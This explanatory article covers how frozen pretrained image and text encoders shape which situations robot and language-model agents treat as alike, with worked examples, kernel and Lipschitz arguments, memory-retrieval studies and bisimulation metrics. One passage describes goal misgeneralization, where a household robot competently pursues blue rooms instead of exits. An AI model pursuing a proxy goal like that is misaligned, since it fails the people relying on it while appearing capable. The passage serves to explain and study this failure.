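# How a frozen learned representation determines which situations an agent treats as alike

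## Frozen encoders and the two ways they can misjudge likeness

A learned agent that acts on images, such as a robot arm with a camera, often consists of two neural networks. The *encoder* turns each observation into a list of numbers, the *embedding*. The *head*, which is usually much smaller, turns the embedding into an action. The agent's builder usually takes an encoder that a laboratory has already trained on a large collection of pictures and leaves it unchanged, or *frozen*, while the head learns the task.

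The head never receives the image itself. If two scenes have the same embedding and the head has no other input, the agent must respond to both the same way. When the embeddings are far apart, what the agent learned about one scene may not carry over to the other. Which situations the agent treats as alike therefore depends on the encoder's training, which had nothing to do with the agent's task.

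### The parts of the agent

*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a method for training a robot arm at MIT to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block onto a target, or fit a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. A camera on the wrist supplies an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder, DINOv3, divides the image into 196 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each. In the head, a small trainable layer condenses the encoder's output into a few vectors, and a three-layer network combines them with readings from the arm's joints to output eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. The arm repeats this process twenty times a second.

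The trainable part of a policy can be a small fraction of the total. *JEPA Dots* (2026) reports parameter counts for two robot policies built on frozen encoders. The smaller policy has 92.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), of which 86.8 million are in the frozen image encoder. The larger policy's encoder has 305 million parameters, but its trainable part still has fewer than 6 million.

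Training therefore has two stages, sometimes years apart. During *pretraining*, the encoder's parameters change before any task exists. During task training, only the head's parameters change, because the error signal stops at the embedding. Normally, neither set of parameters changes once the agent is in use.

The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, including facts the camera may not capture. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 1 when the peg goes in and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here the encoder and head together. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9,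 a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

### What makes two embeddings close

Two measures of closeness between embeddings are common. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between them. For *u* = (3, 4) and *v* = (6, 8), it is √((6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)²) = 5. *Cosine similarity* compares only their directions, by dividing their inner product by the product of their lengths. Here it is (3×6 + 4×8) / (5×10) = 50/50 = 1, the highest possible score. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus cosine similarity, so here it is 0.

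The choice of distance measure can change which embedding is nearest. If we add *w* = (4, 3), *u* is much closer to *w* (about 1.4) than to *v* (5) by Euclidean distance, but closer to *v* by cosine distance (0 against 0.04). The two measures rank neighbours the same way if the builder first scales every embedding to length 1.

Which images an encoder places close together depends on its pretraining objective. Four encoders from 2021 to 2023 cover the main approaches, and newer models such as DINOv3 build on them.

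In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text and used them to train **CLIP**. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for every wrong pairing in the batch. This moves images closer together if the same caption would suit them and farther apart if they call for different words.

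**DINOv2** was trained without text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network on one crop of a picture to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of earlier students, on another crop. This draws the embeddings of one picture's views together, while a separate term spreads the embeddings in a batch apart. The crops are also altered at random. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) lists changes of colour, conversion to grey, blurring and mirror-flipping among these alterations. They push the encoder to ignore such differences.

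He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced **MAE** in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. They hid about three quarters of each image and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. This objective has no term for similarity between images, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* that it still pulls together the embeddings of visible fragments that share a hidden remainder, so these fragments act as matched pairs. Images whose missing parts look different must stay apart, because otherwise the network could not reconstruct those parts.

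**I-JEPA** also hides parts of the image, but it predicts their embeddings instead of their pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the network predicts four hidden blocks from one visible region. Images with similar predictable content get similar embeddings, which can omit pixel detail that can't be predicted from its surroundings. The training loss has no term that pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Instead, an asymmetry between the network that encodes the visible part and the one that encodes the hidden part keeps the model from giving every image the same embedding.

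For an agent, the difference between reconstructing pixels and matching embeddings matters most when the important detail is small. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves both approaches exactly for linear models. Reconstruction favours the features that explain most of the variation in the pixels, including textures, whether or not a later task needs them. Matching embeddings is less prone to this, but it depends on altering the training images in ways that resemble the irrelevant variation. In the linear models, more data does not make up for badly chosen alterations. Real encoders are not linear, so these results only suggest how they tend to behave.

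These tendencies show up in measurements. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze fifteen public encoders and trained the same kind of small network on each to locate objects in simulated robot scenes. With the error of their own first-stage encoder set at 1.00, the position error was 1.19 for CLIP, 0.99 for MAE and 0.94 for DINOv2. When they tried to rebuild images from the embeddings, MAE had by far the lowest pixel error of the three, at 0.11 against 0.25 for DINOv2 and 0.29 for CLIP. So an encoder can keep a lot of visual detail without making object positions easier to read.

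### Why builders freeze the encoder

One reason to freeze an encoder is to reduce computation and memory use. Marangola and colleagues point out that training a frozen-encoder policy skips the computationally intensive step of sending error signals back through the vision network. DRIFT also computes each embedding once and reuses it for up to four passes through the same batch of experience. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) saves memory by storing frozen features instead of the images they came from.

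A second reason to freeze the encoder is to keep the features it learned from natural photographs during pretraining. DRIFT trains entirely in simulation, with quick, rather crude renderings, and then runs on a real arm, so further training could fit the encoder to the look of the simulator. The same experiments offer some support for this. Among comparison policies that learned by imitating a teacher, the version with a frozen encoder inserted the peg in 7 of 30 real trials and the unfrozen version in 2. These numbers are small, but the frozen version also did better on the block-pushing task.

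The third reason for freezing an encoder comes closest to stability. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) favours a frozen encoder for planners that train a predictor to give the next embedding after an action. Rich pretrained features reduce the amount of interaction data the predictor needs, and freezing them separates learning a representation from learning the dynamics. If the encoder kept changing, the embeddings the predictor was learning to predict would change too.

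These are good reasons. None of them, however, has anything to do with whether the encoder's distances suit the task.

### A locked door and a red wall

Suppose a household robot has to leave a room. It should turn the handle if the door is unlocked and fetch the key if the door is locked. Some rooms have red walls and some have blue, but the color doesn't affect what the robot should do.

| | Red walls | Blue walls |
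|---|---|---|
| **Door locked** | fetch the key | fetch the key |
| **Door unlocked** | turn the handle | turn the handle |

For this job, a helpful encoder puts the two situations in each row close together and keeps the rows apart. A robot that touches up paintwork would need the situations grouped by column instead, so no arrangement is right for every task. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) applies the same standard during training, using a loss that brings two observations together only if the policy would need to make the same decision in both.

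A frozen encoder can misjudge likeness in two ways. The first is a *collision*, where two situations that differ in a way that matters get the same or nearly the same embedding. The lock may occupy only a few dozen pixels, and if those pixels barely affect the embedding, the head treats the locked and unlocked doors in the red room as the same situation. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found pairs of clearly different images that CLIP embeds with a cosine similarity above 0.95, including some that differ in the state or condition of an object.

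Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value as Memory*, call the near-miss version "soft aliasing" and prove how much harm it must do. Let ε be the distance between two embeddings and Δ the distance between the two correct patterns of action. Let *L* be the steepest rate at which the head's output can change as its input changes. Then on at least one of the two situations the policy must be wrong by at least

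½ (Δ − *L*ε)

whenever that quantity is positive. With Δ = 1, *L* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the unavoidable error is 0.4. More practice does not lower it. A steeper head would, but a steep head also reacts strongly to camera noise, and when ε is exactly zero no steepness helps. What does help is information from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues gave their robot a short record of its own recent estimates of progress, and success over three real tasks rose by 29.4 percentage points on average. The household robot could likewise remember that it has just tried the handle.

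The second error is sensitivity to *nuisance variation*, a change in the observation that makes no difference to the task. Here the encoder gives distant embeddings to the unlocked door in the red room and the unlocked door in the blue room. Toso and colleagues saw this in a simple maze, where a planner built on frozen DINOv2 features failed to reach its goal after only the background changed.

Unlike an exact collision, this kind of sensitivity can be corrected with more varied training data. The head can learn to turn the handle in both red and blue rooms if training includes both. If training covered only blue rooms, the head may fail in red ones, because training has not constrained its behaviour in the part of the embedding space where the red rooms lie.

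The four training objectives suggest which errors each encoder might make. Captions rarely mention whether a door is locked but may mention a red room, so CLIP is at risk of both errors. MAE has to reconstruct walls that fill most of the picture, so colour should strongly affect its representation. I-JEPA might encode the wall, which is easy to predict from its surroundings, and omit the lock. DINOv2 seems less likely to be misled by colour because its training altered colours at random, but that protection is only partial. Moutakanni and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between altered copies of the same image under the standard recipe, and 0.64 when training used the same alterations but didn't train the encoder to ignore them. A builder would still have to test these inferences on pictures of the actual doors.

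### Failing at the task and succeeding at another

Both errors tend to appear under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use, such as new wallpaper, a heavier peg or a camera knocked sideways. Marangola and colleagues changed the weight and size of objects, their starting positions and the camera view, and also shoved the arm. DRIFT lost about 14% of its earlier success rate. A policy with the same frozen encoder, trained by imitation instead of by reward, lost about 42%, so how well an agent copes does not depend on the encoder alone.

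The choice of encoder still matters a good deal. When the same group replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style image-text encoder, success at peg insertion fell from 82% to 73% in simulation, but from 67% to 10% on the real arm. The simulation results alone would have made the two encoders look nearly interchangeable.

A low success rate can have two different causes. Suppose the household robot was rewarded for getting outside, and trained in a building where every blue room had an unlocked door and every red room a locked one. If its embeddings barely encode the lock but strongly encode the wall colour, the head can earn full reward by heading for blue rooms. In a building with the colours reversed, the robot might dither in the corridor and bump into furniture, in which case its skills have failed to transfer. Or it might plan a sensible route, steer round the furniture, arrive at a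 blue room and pull at a locked door. In this second case, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*, the robot's skills still work, but it uses them to pursue the wrong thing.

Both robots stay indoors and score zero. An observer has to tell them apart by watching where they go and checking whether the second one keeps choosing blue rooms when an open door in a red room is closer.

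## How the trained part turns distances into behaviour

The encoder fixes the distance between two situations, and the head determines how that distance affects the agent's actions. A linear head, a deep network and a policy that copies stored cases can treat the same pair of embeddings quite differently, but none of them can distinguish situations that the encoder maps to the same embedding.

### Embeddings that coincide, or nearly do

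Let φ(*x*) be the embedding of situation *x* and *h* the head, so that the agent's output is *h*(φ(*x*)). If situations *x* and *x*′ collide, then φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′), so *h*(φ(*x*)) = *h*(φ(*x*′)), whatever the size of the head, the training method or the amount of data. A head that picks actions at random must still use the same probabilities in both situations.

When two situations have the same embedding, training can only find the best compromise between them. Suppose locked and unlocked doors have the same embedding and 70% of doors are locked. With one attempt per door, the robot does best by always fetching the key, which is the wrong choice at the other 30%. A head trained to predict values by minimizing squared error learns the average instead. If one situation is worth 1, the other is worth −1 and they are equally common, it predicts 0 for both.

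When two embeddings are close but not identical, the limit depends on the head's steepness, *L*. Formally, this *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest number for which

|*h*(*u*) − *h*(*v*)| ≤ *L* ‖*u* − *v*‖

for every pair of embeddings *u* and *v*. The earlier floor on a policy's error, ½ (Δ − *L*ε), follows directly. The correct answers differ by Δ and the outputs by at most *L*ε, so the two errors must add up to at least Δ − *L*ε, and the larger one is at least half of that.

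*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same inequality to distinguish two kinds of bad generalization. The head may over-generalize between states whose embeddings are closer together than the difference in their values, and under-generalize between states whose embeddings are much farther apart than that difference. For a head with *L* = 1, states whose values differ by 5 need embeddings at least 5 apart.

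The bound limits how much a head's outputs can differ for close embeddings, but the head can still produce the same output for distant ones. This is why the household robot could learn to turn the handle in both red and blue rooms.

For a linear head, *L* is the length of the weight vector. For a standard network, it is at most the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors, so three layers that each stretch distances by up to 4 give an *L* of at most 64. A function that steep can separate most embeddings, so the bound only matters when two situations have very close embeddings. The builder also can't use the bound to predict which of the many permitted functions training will produce.

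### What one example teaches a linear head

That choice is easy to calculate for a linear head, which outputs *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a vector of weights. If training supplies a single example *x* with target *y*, infinitely many weight vectors fit it, but training usually ends at the shortest. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches that solution because it only adds multiples of φ(*x*), and a very small penalty on the size of the weights leads to the same one.

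To find this *minimum-norm* solution, split *w* into a part along φ(*x*) and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds length without changing the prediction for *x*, so the shortest solution leaves it out. What remains is *w* = *a*φ(*x*), and fitting the target requires *a* = *y* / (φ(*x*) · φ(*x*)). Now write *k*(*x*, *x*′) for the inner product φ(*x*) · φ(*x*′). This is the *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new situation *x*′ is

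*f*(*x*′) = *y* *k*(*x*, *x*′) / *k*(*x*, *x*).

Castro and colleagues note that the squared distance between two embeddings is *k*(*x*, *x*) + *k*(*x*′, *x*′) − 2*k*(*x*, *x*′). If every embedding has length 1, the prediction for a new situation is therefore *y*(1 − *d*²/2), where *d* is the distance. It equals *y* at distance 0, falls to zero at √2 and reaches −*y* at 2.

With several examples, the same argument shows that the shortest *w* is a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The prediction becomes

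*f*(*x*′) = Σ αᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′), where *K*α = *y*.

Here *K* is the table of kernel scores between all pairs of training examples, *y* is the list of their targets, and α is the list of coefficients to solve for. If two training situations collide, *K* has two identical rows, so no α can fit different targets for them.

Suppose an agent meets keys and balls, each red or blue. The encoder outputs two numbers, 3 times the colour and 1 times the shape, with red and key coded as +1 and blue and ball as −1. The agent learns that a red key, at (3, 1), is worth 1. The red key's kernel score is 9 + 1 = 10 with itself and 9 − 1 = 8 with a red ball, at (3, −1), so the head predicts 8/10 = 0.8 for the red ball. The red key's score with a blue key, at (−3, 1), is −9 + 1 = −8, so the head predicts −0.8 for the blue key.

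| Scale of colour and shape | Red key (trained) | Red ball | Blue key | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Swapping the scales reverses the two middle predictions, and equal scales make both 0. The training example is the same in every row and fits "red things are good" and "keys are good" equally well, so only the encoder's scales favour one reading over the other. The exact numbers depend on the set-up. For example, if the head also had a constant term, penalized like the other weights, the first row would give 0.82 for the red ball and −0.64 for the blue key.

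### How further data overrules the default

If the agent also learns that the red ball is worth −1, the weights at the original scales must satisfy 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and 3*w*₁ − *w*₂ = −1. The only solution is *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1. The head's output then no longer depends on colour, so this one example has overridden the distances in the representation. The prediction for the blue key rises from −0.8 to 1, although the agent has never seen anything blue.

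It could do so because two examples fix both of the head's weights. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a few hundred examples, all from the same building, may leave many directions undetermined, and there the encoder's default still applies.

The correction becomes harder as the encoder gives the decisive feature a smaller scale. Suppose it gives shape a scale of 0.01. The red key and the red ball are then 0.02 apart and their targets are 2 apart, so the Lipschitz bound requires *L* ≥ 100. The exact solution meets this bound with a shape weight of 100. That weight also magnifies noise, so a disturbance of 0.005 in the shape number shifts the prediction by 0.5.

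Regularization, the usual penalty on large weights, works against this solution. If training minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus 0.01 times the squared length of *w*, the two predictions are 0.995 and −0.995 when shape has scale 1, but only 0.02 and −0.02 when it has scale 0.01. The builder would need 450 copies of each example to bring them to 0.9 and −0.9. If the loss averages the errors rather than summing them, the copies have no effect and only a smaller penalty helps.

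Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, express the general rule in terms of rescaled features. The penalty on each feature is its squared weight divided by its original variance, so using low-variance features is penalised more heavily.

Plain gradient descent is also slow along directions in which the representation varies little, so the problem remains without the penalty. With a step size of 0.05, close to the largest that keeps the colour weight stable, training halves the error on shape in about 3 steps when shape has scale 1, and in about 35,000 steps when it has scale 0.01. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight reduce this gap. At scale 0, the red key and the red ball have the same representation, so the trained part can't separate them whatever the data, penalty or optimizer.

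By default, a frozen encoder leads the agent to treat situations with nearby embeddings alike, but training data can change this unless the embeddings are identical. The builder can estimate how much data this will take and how steep the trained function must be from how strongly the embedding reflects the feature that should decide the behaviour.

### Deeper heads, memory and extra sensors

A deeper head can amplify a faint feature with smaller weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply. To amplify a feature by a factor of 100, a single layer needs a weight of 100, which is 10,000 when squared. Two layers need weights of 10 each, and their squares sum to 200. Three layers need weights of about 4.6 each, and their squares sum to about 65. Depth also allows combinations that a linear head can't represent, such as "red keys and blue balls are good, but red balls and blue keys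 are bad".

The default is harder to work out when the trained part is a multi-layer network. If the network is very wide and its weights barely move during training, the kernel formula still holds, with a kernel that depends on the lengths of the two embeddings and the angle between them. Networks that change more during training learn features of their own, so the builder has to test what carries over. The collision argument applies at any depth, because a network given identical embeddings produces identical outputs.

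Another input can separate situations that the embedding maps to the same point. Suppose shape has vanished from the embedding, leaving (3 × colour, 0), but the gripper weighs each object and adds a third number, +1 for a key and −1 for a ball. Joining two inputs adds their kernels, so the red key again scores 10 with itself and 8 with the red ball, as in the original example. The scale of the sensor matters as much as the scale of a feature inside the embedding. If the weight is in kilograms, a difference of a few grams is a faint feature too.

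Memory is also an extra input, but it helps only once the histories of the two situations differ. A robot that has just arrived at a locked door remembers the same things as one that has just arrived at an unlocked door, so the robot must first do something that turns out differently in the two cases, such as trying the handle.

### Copying the closest case

Some agents have no trained head. A *nearest-neighbour* policy stores past situations with the actions taken in them. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored embedding and copies the action stored with it.

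Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, built an early robotic example called VINN, which opened cabinet doors. They took an image network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained it further on frames from 71 demonstrations without using the recorded actions. After that the encoder stayed fixed. For each new camera image, the robot found the *k* closest demonstration frames and averaged their actions, giving a frame at distance *d*ᵢ a weight proportional to e^(−*d*ᵢ):

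*a* = Σ e^(−*d*ᵢ) *a*ᵢ / Σ e^(−*d*ᵢ)

If the two closest frames are at distances 1 and 2, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Distances of 11 and 12 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between the distances. A scene unlike every demonstration therefore still produces an action, with no warning that the scene is unfamiliar. Detecting this requires a separate check of the raw distances.

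Such a policy also responds to corrections differently from a linear head. Suppose the earlier encoder, which scales colour by 3 and shape by 1, is used with three stored cases: the red key with value 1, the red ball with −1 and the blue ball with −1. A linear head trained on these cases learns to rely on shape and correctly gives the blue key 1. A policy that copies the single nearest case gives it −1, because the blue key is 2 away from the blue ball and 6 away from the red key. The stored cases can't change how much colour counts, so the builder has to store a blue key too or change the distance.

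Copying still has advantages when data is scarce. In 30 trials on the three cabinets from the demonstrations, VINN opened the door 80% of the time. A trained head on the same frozen embeddings managed 53.3%. Pari and colleagues then covered parts of one cabinet, with ten trials per condition:

| What they covered | Trained head | VINN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% |
| Signs and handle | 10% | 70% |
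| Signs, handle and one bin | 0% | 50% |
| Signs, handle and both bins | 0% | 0% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but the trained head's success fell too steeply to be due to chance. VINN failed completely once all the landmarks were gone, including signs and bins irrelevant to opening a door. Its robustness depended on what the encoder used to distinguish views.

The encoder's extra training mattered even more. With plain ImageNet features, the nearest-neighbour policy opened no doors. Yet its average error in predicting actions on held-out demonstrations was 0.098, close to VINN's 0.092, so comparing the two encoders on recorded data alone would have given little reason to prefer either.

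The number of neighbours, *k*, also matters. If *k* is too small, the actions become jerky, and if it is too large, unrelated frames influence them. Pari and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond *k* = 20.

### Agents that look up their own past

Many language-model agents use the same method with text. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The agent stores each past task with what it did. When a new task arrives, a text encoder embeds the request, and the agent retrieves the stored tasks with the highest cosine similarity and adds them to the language model's prompt as examples.

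The language model can ignore a retrieved example, so distance controls behaviour less here than in VINN, but in practice the model often copies. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, for medical records, driving and network security, and found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output. Copying helps when the stored case is right and applies to the current task. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports that a robot agent with fixed weights succeeded in 15 of 100 trials without retrieved memories and in 49 of 100 with them.

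Both of the encoder's errors appear in these systems. One is sensitivity to nuisance variation, where the encoder rates two situations as less alike because their wording or objects differ. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of "I want an Amazon Prime membership" and "Sign me up for Amazon Prime", whose similarity score may be below 0.85. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 would then miss the relevant memory.

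Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, measured this with household tasks and a small text encoder that outputs 384 numbers. The score was mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant case ranks above every irrelevant one. The method that scored best on familiar objects fell from 0.844 to 0.592 when the object names were new. Summaries that left out the object names fell less, from 0.754 to 0.671. Each group had only 18 queries, and the memory held fewer relevant cases for some of the new ones, which may explain part of the drop.

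Krishnan also attributes some near-collisions to the encoder averaging the vectors of all the words in a text, which largely discards their order. For example, "Take the apple, then heat it" gets a vector close to that of the same steps reversed.

Opposite instructions cause a similar problem. "Heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" share most of their content, so their content embeddings are highly similar. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that adds tags for the operation and its target to the similarity score, and attaches a warning when a retrieved case has a known opposite. If every stored case scores below 0.35, the agent gets no memory.

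Removing the warnings cut the score on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, from 96.7 to 78.7. On web tasks, where opposite operations are rare, the score fell only from 45.6 to 43.8. This suggests the warnings prevented real confusions, although the ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks. Removing the tags cut the ScienceWorld score to 80.3, but they also affect how the system organizes and deletes memories, so this drop doesn't measure retrieval alone. Ordinary embedding retrieval still helped, scoring 84.8 on ScienceWorld compared with 80.6 for the same model without memory.

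Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) measure false matches more directly in *COUNTERMEM*. Suppose an agent once wrote a database query for people aged "at least 18" with the condition "> 18", and stored the correction "≥ 18". A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks almost the same, but applying the correction would introduce an error.

On look-alike tasks of this kind, an agent using ReasoningBank, an existing similarity-based memory, retrieved guidance 88.2% of the time. It succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks, with a harmful-use rate of 27.6%. Pu and colleagues' system stores the conditions under which each correction applies and checks them against the new task. It succeeded on 49.8% of the tasks, with a harmful-use rate of 11.8%. When they removed the stored conditions, the harmful-use rate rose to 34.2%.

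A better encoder can't solve every retrieval problem, because the number of dimensions also limits which sets of items can be retrieved. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) considers a memory of *n* items in which every set of *k* items should be retrievable by some query. Each set needs its own query vector. If the chosen items must score higher than the rest by a clear margin, these vectors can't be too close together, and only a limited number fit in a given number of dimensions.

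An encoder needs at least 425 dimensions to retrieve any set of 100 items from a million with a score gap of 0.2, which is more than Krishnan's encoder has. For any set of 10 items, the minimum is 52, though practical requirements are higher. This limit matters much less for an agent that has a few hundred memories and retrieves a handful at a time.

Memory can also fail for reasons other than a misjudged distance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these cases, a language-model judge traced the failure to a memory item the agent had followed. The most common fault, at 20%, was an incorrect item. A smaller share involved valid items that the agent applied outside their scope.

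Deleting a bad item may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the records of runs that followed a faulty rule stay in memory, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again.

Even the right case can mislead an agent that copies it literally. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,391 tasks that repeated an earlier procedure with new names, files or dates. The system picked a reusable case for 94.8% of the tasks. The agent succeeded 51.6% of the time when the prompt included the full record of that case, and 62.3% of the time when it instead included a short note that kept the procedure and listed the details to look up again.

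## Stating which situations should count as alike

More data, a steeper head or a better memory can correct an encoder's distances, but only if the builder knows which distances are wrong. This was easy to know for the household robot, because differences in the lock matter and differences in wall colour don't. Most tasks involve far more situations than anyone could sort by hand, so the builder needs a rule for working out from the task which situations count as alike.

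The usual rule in reinforcement learning is *bisimulation*. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probability, to each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure finds the groups. It starts with all states in one group and separates any two for which some action earns different rewards. It then separates states from which some action leads to the current groups with different probabilities, and repeats this step until the groups stop changing.

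*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) shows that exact bisimulation is brittle, using an example with four states and one action. From states *s* and *t*, the action leads to either *u* or *v*, and only *v* gives a reward. If *s* leads to *v* with probability 0.50 and *t* leads to *v* with probability 0.51, then *s* and *t* are not bisimilar, however small the reward. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so a builder who applied the rule strictly would find hardly any two situations alike.

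### From a yes or no to a distance

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. In the scaling that Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006) use in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, it is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of [ |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*t*, *a*)| + γ *W*(*P*(*s*, *a*), *P*(*t*, *a*)) ].

Here *R* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and *P*(*s*, *a*) gives the probabilities of the possible next states. The formula uses the action for which the two states differ most. The distance between two states is 0 if they are bisimilar and positive otherwise.

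The term *W* is the *Wasserstein distance*, which Ferns and colleagues explain as a shipping cost. The first list of probabilities represents supplies at various places, and the second represents demands. Moving one unit between two places costs the distance *d* between them, and *W* is the cost of the cheapest plan that meets every demand. For example, one state might lead to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and the hall with probability 0.3, while the other leads to each with probability 0.5. If the kitchen and the hall are 4 apart, the cheapest plan moves 0.2 units over that distance, so *W* = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. When each action has only one possible outcome, *W* is the distance between the two next states.

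Moving probability from one state to another is weighted by *d*, the distance between them, so moving it between two rooms that differ only in wallpaper adds nothing to the total. A simpler measure, *total variation*, compares the probabilities of each next state one by one and would treat those two rooms as entirely different outcomes.

The distance *d* appears on both sides of the formula, but the formula has only one solution. If two guesses at the full table of distances differ by at most *D* on any pair, putting both through the right-hand side brings them closer together. The reward gaps are the same for both. The shipping costs differ by at most *D*, because each plan moves one unit in total, and the discount shrinks that difference to at most γ*D*. A solution comes out unchanged, so any difference between two solutions would have to both shrink and stay the same, which is impossible.

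The same argument justifies computing the distances by starting from a table of zeros and applying the formula repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 passes bring every distance to within 0.01 of its true value. Each pass takes a lot of computation, though. In the 2006 experiments, the exact method took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states and failed on one with 100. Nobody can fill in such a table for every possible camera image, so the metric is mainly useful for small models of a task and as a target for learning.

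What the builder gets in return is a guarantee about value. If *V* is the value of a state under the best policy, then

|*V*(*s*) − *V*(*t*)| ≤ *d*(*s*, *t*).

The proof follows the recursion. For any action, two states' values differ by at most the reward gap plus the discounted gap in expected future value. If the values of the next states never differ by more than *d*, the expected future values can't differ by more than the shipping cost. The bound also limits the error from merging states. If the builder merges states that each lie within ε of a chosen central state, the best values in the merged problem are off by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 20ε at a discount factor of 0.9.

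The guarantee holds in only one direction, because states with equal values can be far apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives an example in which one state gives a reward at every step for action *a* and another gives the same reward for action *b*. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, both states have a value of 10, and the distance between them is also 10. The distance is large because the metric compares the same action in both states, and each action is rewarded in only one of them.

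### The distances in the door scene

The household robot gets one attempt at each door. Turning the handle ends the attempt, with a reward of 1 if the door is unlocked and 0 if it is locked. Fetching the key gives no reward and leaves the robot in the same room, facing an unlocked door. The discount factor is 0.9.

For a locked and an unlocked door in the red room, the two actions give:

- **Turn the handle:** the rewards differ by 1 and both attempts are over, so the total is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
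- **Fetch the key:** the rewards are equal and both robots now face an unlocked door in a red room, so the total is 0.

The larger of these is 1, so the distance is 1.

Turning the handle of an unlocked door has the same result in the red and blue rooms. Fetching the key changes nothing, so it leads back to the same pair of situations. The distance *x* between them must therefore satisfy *x* = 0.9*x*, so *x* is 0. Turning the handle of a locked door also has the same result in both rooms, and fetching the key leads to the unlocked pair. Since that pair is at distance 0, the locked pair is too.

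An image encoder may order the pairs in reverse. The values in the last column below are invented, but they are what one would expect from an encoder that represents walls strongly and locks weakly.

| Pair | Bisimulation distance | Possible encoder distance |
|---|---|---|
| Locked doors, red and blue walls | 0 | 0.30 |
| Locked and unlocked doors, red walls | 1 | 0.02 |

The two columns use different units, so the builder should compare the order of their values, not the sizes. Multiplying every embedding by a constant would not correct the order.

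An encoder that grouped situations by value alone would put the unlocked and locked doors close together, although they call for different actions. The unlocked door is worth 1 and the locked door 0.9, since the robot can fetch the key and leave one step later.

### Variants that merge more

The maximum over actions makes the metric cautious, because two states can end up far apart over an action that no sensible agent would take. Castro proposed an *on-policy* version, which compares what happens when the agent follows a given policy π:

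*d*(*s*, *t*) = |*R*(*s*, π) − *R*(*t*, π)| + γ *W*(*P*(*s*, π), *P*(*t*, π)).

It bounds differences in value under that policy in the same way. States that are close under it lead to similar rewards and futures, however different they look. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses this version for language-model agents.

The distances depend heavily on the policy. If the household robot follows the best policy, the locked and unlocked doors are 1.9 apart. A robot at the unlocked door earns a reward of 1 immediately, which contributes 1 to the distance. A robot at the locked door earns the same reward a step later, when the first robot has already finished, which adds 0.9. If the robot only fetches keys, it never earns a reward, so all the doors are at distance 0.

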